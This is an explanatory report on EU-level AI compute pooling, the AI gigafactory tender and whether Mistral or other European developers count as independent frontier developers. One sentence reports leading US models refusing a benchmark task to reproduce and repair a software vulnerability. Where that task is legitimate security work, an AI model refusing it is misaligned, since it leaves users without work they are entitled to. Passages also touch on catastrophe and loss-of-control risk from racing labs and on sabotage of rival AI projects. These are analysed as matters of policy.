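# EU-Level AI Compute Pooling and National AI Champions in France and Germany

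## What is being pooled, what is a national champion, and why count developers?

The European Union and its member states have set out to jointly fund computing sites large enough to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some member states also back particular companies. France supports Mistral, a Paris firm that builds its own AI models. Germany supports domestic computing sites and the company formed by the merger of Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The two policies may help or hinder each other. Shared computing sites could let more European companies train leading models, or they could draw money and staff into one common effort and leave fewer companies able to train them.

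### What training a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability available at the time. Developers make one by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and images, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. This takes thousands of specialised chips, electricity to run them, large stores of data, staff with rare skills, and money. Most of the money goes on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, notes that leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

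Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final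 runs took 23 and 12 percent. To compete at the frontier, a company therefore needs a very large machine for most of the year, every year, and three months of access is not enough. A follower can perhaps skip some of the experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### The European programmes and the champions

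The EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It has deployed twelve, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. It also oversees nineteen AI Factories, supercomputing centres that offer AI services to researchers, start-ups and companies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced the next stage in July 2026, a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, which would be industry-led sites, each with a very large number of state-of-the-art AI chips.

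InvestAI, which the EU announced in February 2025, is the financial side. It aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The European Commission describes the €20 billion as a combination of money from the EU, the European Investment Bank and national budgets, and private investment that the public money is meant to attract. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend €20 billion on compute in roughly half a year.

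A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts or political support as its country's contender in an industry. Mistral fits this description. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) names it as the capability that France might bring to a European coalition. For Germany, the paper proposes the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body known for software maintenance, which suggests that Germany's choice of champion has been much less settled than France's.

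### Four things that states can pool

Pooling means that several states pay jointly for a resource and share access to it or control over it. Much depends on which resource.

States can pool the purchase of computing time. Under the gigafactory tender, private consortia will build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and several states will jointly buy hours on them. The public side acts as an anchor customer, meaning it commits in advance to buy a share of the capacity so that others will finance construction. Brookings recommends similar joint procurement to middle powers. A company that trains on such a machine can still choose its own model and keep the weights.

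InvestAI pools investment capital. How that capital affects a developer's independence depends on the terms. A loan usually leaves technical decisions to the developer, while a shareholding with a veto may not.

Organizations can also pool research. OpenEuroLLM, which *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) lists among Europe's sovereignty projects, brings universities and companies together to develop open-source language models. The partners share methods and results, and each can still use what it learns to build something else.

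The last possibility is joint control over a model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", a single jointly governed institution with frontier-scale compute, named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sketches a larger version for a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. It would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere–Aleph Alpha.

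A joint purchase of computing time is compatible with any number of national champions and may even create new ones, whereas joint control replaces the developers that join it. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a buyer large enough to keep a site in business can attach conditions to the computing time it allocates, and conditions on what users may train or release are a form of control.

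### Who counts as an independent frontier developer

An organisation counts as a developer if it can train a model near the frontier (the capability test) and it alone decides what to train and what to release (the control test). Two companies that merge become one developer, even if they come from different countries.

The capability test cannot use a fixed amount of compute, because the frontier moves. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Epoch projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027. "Near" therefore has to mean a short distance behind the best models at the time.

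A developer can count as independent even if it relies on American chips. The Austrian institute oiip judges independence at every layer of AI technology, from chips upward, to be implausible for virtually every state. Requiring this would reduce Europe's count to zero under any policy, so the count could not be used to compare policies. The drawback is that the count can include developers whose hardware supply a foreign government could cut off.

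Foreign shareholders affect the count only through the powers they hold. A foreign investor with a minority stake and no say over training or release does not change it. If a foreign parent can cancel a training run, however, its European subsidiary does not count as an independent developer. The same reasoning applies to governments, which may hold a special-rights share, a very small shareholding with powers far beyond its size. If those powers only let the state block a sale, the developer is still independent and may even remain so because of them. Chatham House, the London institute, recommends that middle powers be able to stop acquisitions of strategic AI assets. If the powers extend to what the company trains or publishes, the company fails the control test.

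A company can be independent and still have to obey the law, since every company must. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic halt access to its leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic still counts as an independent developer because it chose to build those models and remained free to choose the next ones.

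Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download, so that others can run and modify the model. Publishing them does not count against a developer under the control test, because publication is itself a decision about release. Downloaded weights do not help a developer meet the capability test. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have "AI latency", meaning shared compute, shared datasets and national teams practised in adapting open-weight models and ready to build a good-enough substitute if access to foreign systems fails. Europe could follow their advice fully and be well prepared for a crisis, yet still have no independent frontier developer.

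### Why the number might matter

The number of developers matters partly because each independent one complicates an agreement to limit AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers AI far beyond human ability likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that Grok-3 exceeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but the ban was not enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A European company near the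 frontier could be that developer and would shorten the interval. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to bring such developers in or suppress them, and they want few parties to have the power to amend the terms.

However, only states sign treaties. Three developers in one country mean more inspection work but bring only one government into the negotiations. If France has one champion and Germany another, both governments have a company to protect.

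Numbers may also affect speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. With N labs of equal size, each counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, but it keeps the whole gain from arriving early. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

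Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. In Gan's calibration the threshold is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. The table gives the results for the "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

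| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's worked scenario and fitted the model to it. The direction of the effect deserves more attention, but it also depends on an assumption. If each additional lab brings its own fixed quantity of danger, adding labs beyond the third does not necessarily intensify the race, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. Five American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, so a European entrant would be at least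 the sixth, and it would start with far less compute than the equal share the model assumes. Its effect would therefore probably be much smaller than the large change the table shows between two labs and three.

Larger powers are another source of pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that fears a rival's AI project can spy on it, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power and, at the extreme, bomb it. Any project that a rival finds intolerable is therefore at risk. The paper is chiefly about the United States and China, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the logic holds for any pair of rival countries. The risk is greatest for a project that might win outright, and rivals have little reason to sabotage a European company some distance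 behind the leaders. Leicht expects more ordinary American pressure through trade and security cooperation, along with tempting offers of data centres or export exemptions to whichever partner will defect.

None of this shows that having one developer is safest. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single project that seeks a monopoly, and they class a CERN for AI as a variant of that strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the risks of several possible futures. It rates the risks of misuse and loss of control as high in a lightly regulated world of competing companies. For a single American national project, it rates the risk of misuse as low, but the risk of losing control of AI as equally high, and the risks of war and lasting entrenchment of bad rule as high.

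### The case for more developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, puts the opposing view most directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human ability in all areas. The paper argues that with one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, customers would lose the benefit of competition, and a small group could seize power more easily. Rivals can also push one another towards safety by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. The paper concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stresses its uncertainty. It concerns American projects, but the point about concentrated power applies more strongly to countries that have no project.

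The June shutdown made that point concrete for Europeans. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported talk of a "wake-up call", and Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, links the episode to a growing European appetite for AI sovereignty. Leicht is more pessimistic, arguing that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and barely considered its allies, so they had nothing to negotiate about. Hosting a developer also brings legal leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction without a frontier developer, which therefore cannot regulate a model at the point of creation.

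The literature on middle powers is divided on whether a home-grown developer is the right remedy. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI strategies, though one of its options is to commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. A later Forethought essay advises middle powers against frontier development because catching up looks too hard. It recommends that they secure access and build factories, robots and chips as leverage. Leicht presents the $500 billion project as a last resort if the frontier proves decisive and America proves unreliable.

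Even if Europe needs a developer of its own, it doesn't follow that it needs two. A single European developer would make the whole EU less exposed to US government decisions. But unless France and Germany shared control of it, one would depend on the other.

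## Which European developers are near the frontier today?

Mistral is the only EU developer with a recent general-purpose model comparable to the leading American and Chinese ones, and that model is probably more than six months behind the best of them. The other EU developers build smaller models or different kinds of models, or have published too little to show how close they are to the frontier.

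### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many specialised parts, so it uses only 49 billion of its about one trillion parameters for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres.

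The most useful outside measure is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Version 5, released on 27 October, combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. In one coding test, an AI agent changes real open-source software and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Another test consists of research-level physics problems. The scores below are from that release, except those for the Mistral models, which come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* and a minor update of the same version.

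| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 5 |

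Large 4 is a big advance on Mistral's earlier models, but it is still ten points below Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts it tenth of 23 models in one comparison on the index and calls it mid-pack. (Le Chonk, internet slang for a very fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.)

Large 4 scored higher on the previous version of the index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported a score of 38 for the preview in early October. This was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, though it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Version 5 of the index cut the preview's score to 25. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, reports that twelve open-weight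 models lost 12 to 16 points in the change, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

The drop has two plausible explanations. Questions that are private or have withheld answers now make up 60 percent of the index, so a model gains less from having seen public test questions in training. The new tests may also be harder, particularly for weaker models. Most open-weight models scored under 10 percent on the new test in which agents carry out scientific work. The drop alone does not show which explanation matters more. Either way, 26 is a better guide than 38 to how Large 4 performs on unfamiliar work.

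The index leaves out some of the abilities Mistral promotes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists multilingual and image-understanding tests as additional evaluations, outside the main score. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, and advertises the model's ability to locate things in images. On one test of that ability, Large 4 beat GPT-6 Astra by 42 percent to 41, a margin that Maier rightly dismisses.

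Mistral makes bolder claims about cybersecurity, which is also outside the index. Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero only because they refused the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled. On the wider cyber index that includes this test, Large 4 scored 51 percent, behind open models from Xiaomi (56) and DeepSeek (57), according to the chart Mistral published with the weights.

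Mistral also calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. On the maintainer test, it reports 19.7 percent for Large 4 and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek's model. That 0.4-point lead means very little, because a recent version of the DeepSeek model scored 28 percent when Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own agent software. Mistral's other lead was on a test of command-line work, where Large 4 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 40. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 percent on that test, and Moonshot published that model's weights six days after Mistral published Large 4's.

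Large 4 is also expensive for its score. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged at the preview stage that the model could not rival Anthropic's or OpenAI's and that its running cost was its biggest flaw. The final release costs about half as much as the preview, at $2.06 per index task on its highest setting, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores more than twice as high.

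### How many months behind?

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. This matters because every benchmark is a product of its era, and a single fixed set of benchmarks misleads when applied to all models (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*).

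On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows every day until its developer releases a better one. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The method understates the lag behind the leading companies' private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

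Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but the published dates allow a rough minimum:

- Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.
- Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing it as an open model on 21 August, so some closed model had matched it by 18 May at the latest.
- Large 4 trailed Moonshot's open model in Downing's October comparison. If that model was Kimi K3, Large 4 was at least 164 days behind when its own weights came out, and 199 days behind on 3 December.

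That puts the minimum lag at about six and a half months. The estimate mixes two indices, and the minimum no longer holds if Downing's comparison used the newer Kimi model. The maximum is harder to estimate, but a lag of much more than a year seems unlikely because Large 4 is only six points below GLM-5.3, which was still new in August.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* reports that Mistral's first flagship ranked third of 43 models at its release in February 2024. But it only tied with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so it was at least eight months behind OpenAI. Mistral's lag in months may therefore be no worse now than it was then. Its rank has fallen because more companies, many of them Chinese, now sit between it and the frontier. Customers who want the best open model can now choose from several that are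 ahead of Mistral's.

### Training compute and computing sites

Test scores show what a model can do, while training compute shows what its developer can afford to try. Large 4's can be estimated from the hardware. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports roughly two months of training and rounds the number of chips up to 4,000. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large runs of this type typically achieve perhaps 20 to 40 percent of that. With Mistral's own figure of 3,800 chips, this gives

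3,800 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × (0.2 to 0.4) ≈ 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations.

The amount of training text implied by these estimates provides a check on them. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 10^25 operations on 49 billion active parameters would mean 34 trillion tokens, and twice as much compute would mean 68 trillion. Because 68 trillion tokens would be a very large amount of text, the lower end of the range is more plausible. The total could be higher if Mistral used 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform twice as fast, but even running nonstop at full 8-bit speed, they would have reached only about 10^26 operations.

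Training Mistral's largest model probably took between a tenth and a fifth of 10^26 operations, a level Grok-3 had passed twenty months earlier. The estimate excludes all experiments and the three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) between the preview and the release of the weights.

The computing sites differ even more. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the machines that trained Large 4 would draw seven to eight megawatts. American developers now build single sites of a gigawatt or more, about 130 times as much. This ratio compares one training cluster with one large site, not all the chips each company has, and Mistral may well own more than it used for this run. Still, Mistral ran the public preview on the same infrastructure that had trained the model, which suggests that it has little spare capacity.

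According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company recently raised €3 billion, the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about a month, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Mistral also has to pay for products and expansion abroad from its €3 billion.

The ranking depends on more than compute, however. Z.ai is also far smaller than the American leaders, but its GLM-5.3 scores six points higher than Mistral's Large 4. Mistral could plausibly catch up with the leading Chinese open models through better training methods. It seems much less likely to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI that way, because they can copy good methods too and have the compute to test far more of them.

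### Cohere–Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had largely stopped competing at the frontier before it and Cohere announced their merger in April 2026, at a combined valuation of $20 billion. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha* dates the company's switch from training foundation models (large general models that others build on) to software for businesses and public bodies to September 2024. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, lists Aleph Alpha's older Luminous models as deprecated. One version of their successor, Pharia, had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

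Aleph Alpha may be returning to model building with Kolibri, which it released at the start of October 2026. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) describes Kolibri as a language model for public administration and industry. Version 1.1 followed on 23 November. LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Aleph Alpha* lists Kolibri's coding grade as unknown for lack of benchmark data. Any estimate of its training compute, or of how many months it lags behind the frontier, would be guesswork.

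Cohere and Aleph Alpha are not frontier developers. In October, Large 4 ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, which put it ahead of any model in the comparison from Cohere, a Canadian company. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, Cohere's Command A+ stands out for its quick response and its North Mini Code for its low price, but neither is among the most capable models. Cohere and Aleph Alpha may still have a sound business, since a ministry that wants to process files on its own servers doesn't necessarily need the best model in the world.

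Under the control test, the merged company counts as European if managers in Germany, rather than Canada, decide what it trains. The starting count excludes it either way, because it does not pass the capability test.

### Public projects and specialist companies

Soofi S, released in 2026, is the most ambitious public model Germany has produced. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026), a consortium of German research institutions trained it on 27 trillion tokens, entirely on machines in Germany. The same rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 5 × 10^23 operations, at most a twentieth of the estimate for Large 4.

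The consortium reported very good results for a model of this size, but Soofi's scores on GPQA, a hard science benchmark, are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), outsiders searched the published training data and found reworded GPQA test questions in English and machine-translated German. The consortium had meant to include only practice questions that teach the format of such tests, and it documented the mistake in a new version of its report in July. Outsiders could find the error because the consortium had published its training data. The leading companies do not publish theirs, so similar errors in their models would be much harder for outsiders to find.

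OpenEuroLLM also develops open models. Maier reports that Mistral, in its model card, ranks Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones. If that ranking is right, no OpenEuroLLM model is closer to the frontier than Large 4. Neither consortium clearly passes or fails the control test. The partners decide together what to train and release, but they need public money for each new model, so a funder could stop the next one by not renewing a grant.

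Black Forest Labs, from Freiburg in Germany, trains its own models, called FLUX, to generate and edit images. It may well be near the front of its field, but its models are not general-purpose. They cannot write software or analyse a contract, and an index of text and coding tasks does not measure how good they are at images. If this list counted developers that are good at one branch of AI, rather than only those that can build general AI, it would have many more European entries.

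The Spanish company Multiverse Computing also appears in Artificial Analysis' listings, where its HyperNova 60B was the second-fastest model in July 2026, at 436 tokens a second. Multiverse specialises in compressing models that others have trained, and made this one from an open-weight OpenAI model. The work is useful, but it depends on other developers continuing to publish their weights.

### The starting count

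Any cutoff for "near the frontier" is somewhat arbitrary. A strict cutoff is six months behind the best publicly available model, a standard Amazon's Ergo only just meets. A loose cutoff is twelve months. At the present pace, the leaders release several new models in that time, so a developer further behind is better described as following.

Mistral clearly passes the control test. It chose to train a trillion-parameter model, delayed releasing the weights for three weeks of outside testing, and wrote its own licence, which requires companies to make a separate deal with Mistral before offering the model as a service. Its shareholders include Samsung, Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and the announcement of its latest funding round mentions no investor power over training or release. This is weak evidence because such announcements rarely mention those powers, but nothing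 in Mistral's conduct suggests that investors control these decisions.

| Developer | Near the frontier? | Who decides | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Strict: no. Loose: yes | The company | Nvidia chips and outside capital |
| Cohere–Aleph Alpha | No, on present evidence | The merged Canadian-German company | Business and government customers |
| Black Forest Labs | No, image models only | The company | Outside capital |
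| Soofi | No | A German research consortium | Public money and others' machines |
| OpenEuroLLM | No | A European consortium | Public money and others' machines |
| Multiverse Computing | No | The company | Open weights from other developers |

The EU therefore starts with no independent frontier developer under the strict reading and one, Mistral, under the loose reading. Mistral's estimated lag exceeds the strict limit by only a few weeks, so a good new release could bring it within the limit. But if its next large model came a year late, or if another company bought Mistral and took over its training decisions, the loose count would also fall to zero. No other European developer is close enough to take its place.

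## How does the EU's AI gigafactory scheme work?

Each of the EU's planned AI gigafactories must eventually have at least 120 megawatts of power, about fifteen times what the machines that trained Mistral Large 4 draw. Private consortia build the sites, and the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time on them for five years. The consortia can show that promise to banks and investors when they raise money for construction.

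### From InvestAI to the tender

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, with plans for four gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's draft funding model of July 2025 included an "InvestAI Facility" coordinated with the European Investment Bank. This guarantee programme would take on part of the investors' risk so that they would invest more of their own money.

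Companies and consortia submitted 76 expressions of interest in a first call in 2025. After this strong response, the EU raised the number of sites it would support to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

EuroHPC still needed a legal mandate to support such sites. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, provided it on 16 January 2026 with Regulation 2026/150. The regulation allowed the public side either to pay part of the equipment cost directly or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU's pre-tender guidance would have let each consortium choose between the two. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an essay from the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, notes that the tender of 30 July 2026 kept only the promise to buy computing time.

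The choice makes a large difference to a builder because a grant can help pay for the chips when the consortium orders them, while payments for computing time begin only once the site is running.

### How a site gets built and paid for

Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a bid is eligible only if the host country has sent a formal letter promising to pay its share. The promise binds the government if any consortium wins with a site in its territory, and lapses if none does.

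A consortium then bids. Its members may come from any EuroHPC state, any OECD country, including the United States, or several other partner countries, but the lead company must be under EU control and the site must be in the EU. Under EuroHPC's definition, control can come from a special-rights share or a veto as well as from majority ownership. A European company in which an American investor holds strong vetoes might be unable to lead a bid.

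Independent experts and financial specialists assess the bids. Technical quality and financial feasibility each make up 40 percent of the first score, and potential impact makes up the other 20 percent. Bids that score below 60 out of 100 are eliminated. EuroHPC then ranks the rest with a formula that combines this score with the size of the site and the price of its computing time.

EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the award. EuroHPC JU's guidance says member states will have no role in evaluation or selection. Unless the states abstain, this is hard to reconcile with the Board's membership, which EuroHPC JU lists as the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. Governments are kept out because, if a government could choose which company received its money, the payment might count as State aid, a national subsidy that generally needs the Commission's approval. The rule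 also limits what a government can do for a national champion, so France cannot reserve its contribution for a consortium that includes Mistral.

The winning consortia pay for the building, the equipment and the running costs. EuroHPC estimates the investment at €4–5 billion or more per site. Each consortium has up to 18 months after signing the contract to open its site. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in the first half of 2027, those sites should open by the end of 2028. After a technical audit, the EU and the host country pay in instalments over five years.

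EuroHPC and the host country each get a share of a gigafactory's computing hours, and the host government decides who uses its share. Germany could give its hours to a university, a ministry or Cohere–Aleph Alpha, within EU subsidy rules. Countries without a site can also buy hours.

The consortium sells the remaining capacity to any customers it can find. These sales are the largest part of the business and its biggest commercial risk.

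### The two lots and the sums

EuroHPC divided the tender into two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large sites. It measures size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022, although it expects consortia to install newer chips.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
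| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU payment per site, Phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU payment per site, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The maximum EU contribution is therefore

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion.

States must at least match it, which brings the public total to €10 billion. But the EU has committed money only for Phase 1, under the budget that ends in 2027:

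4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion.

The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget (2028–2034), on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC, and on each consortium meeting the terms of its contract. A bid must contain a binding plan for the expansion, but the 12 months to carry it out start only when the money is available.

If the money to expand them never comes, the sites could stay much smaller than the name "gigafactory" suggests. EuroHPC estimates that JUPITER, its most powerful existing machine for AI, equals about 24,000 H100s. A medium site would open with almost the same computing power, and a large one with about 1.7 times as much. Both would need the expansion to reach the three or four times JUPITER's computing power that the regulation requires of a gigafactory. Even then, a large site that only met the minimum size would have about a seventh of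 the power of the gigawatt sites that American developers are now building.

EuroHPC also caps the EU payment at 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. This includes chips, storage, networking and cooling, but not the building. To receive the maximum, a large site would have to spend

€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

on equipment alone, which is more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as the minimum for an entire site. Suppose that a site costs €5 billion and that 70 percent of this goes on equipment. The EU would then pay at most €595 million. So the three large sites will probably fall short of their combined €3 billion unless they grow well beyond the minimum size. A medium site needs only about €2.9 billion of equipment to qualify for its full €500 million.

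The scheme is officially expected to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) describes it as a €30 billion bid to catch up, but stresses that the EU has committed only about €1 billion and that the chips will still be American.

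Building seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion, which is roughly the combined total of €30 billion. Investors and banks have to find all the construction money first, because the sites earn the public €10 billion as income after they open. The public money therefore doesn't cover a third of construction, even though it is a third of the combined total. A signed contract with the EU and a national government should make investors and banks more willing to lend.

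### Why the Commission prefers to buy computing time

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission also hopes the sites will provide steady demand for European chip designers.

Public budgets could not easily pay for seven sites outright, so the Commission's approach is to act as an anchor customer. Investors mainly fear funding an expensive data centre and finding no one to rent its chips, which lose value quickly. Five years of guaranteed public payments remove part of that risk. EuroHPC JU expects this arrangement to attract more private money than the public sector spends.

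Buying computing time also protects taxpayers from some of the risk that comes with a grant. The EU and the host government pay an agreed price for the time once the site opens, so they will have paid nothing for it if a consortium runs out of money halfway through construction. EuroHPC also requires the price per unit of performance in Phase 2 to be no higher than in Phase 1, before adjustments for inflation and hardware trends, so the EU and the host government should share in the benefit of better chips.

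The weakness is that the guarantee may be too small to persuade investors, which is Deutsche Telekom's complaint.

### What countries have pledged

Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement when the tender opened, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. They are the five most populous (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), Sweden, Finland, Denmark, the three Baltic states, Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria had not signed. At most seven projects can win, so some of the eighteen will probably not get a site, even if a few projects span several countries.

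The specifications contain an annex of national pledges, so that bidders can see how much money is available in each country. The planned contributions vary widely.

| Country | Planned contribution | EU payment it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €1 billion | One large site, both phases |
| Portugal | Up to €200 million | One large site, Phase 1 |
| France | €100 million | One medium site, Phase 1 |

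Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports the French figure, and The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports the Portuguese one. France could not host a large site with €100 million alone, because Phase 1 requires €200 million of national money. It could add to its pledge or find a partner, since several states may contribute to the same project.

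France, home to the EU's leading AI developer, Mistral, has pledged a tenth as much as Germany, which has no developer near the frontier. This may be reasonable, because Mistral trains in its own data centres and needs shared computing time less than a German start-up does. The smaller pledge may also just reflect the state of the French budget.

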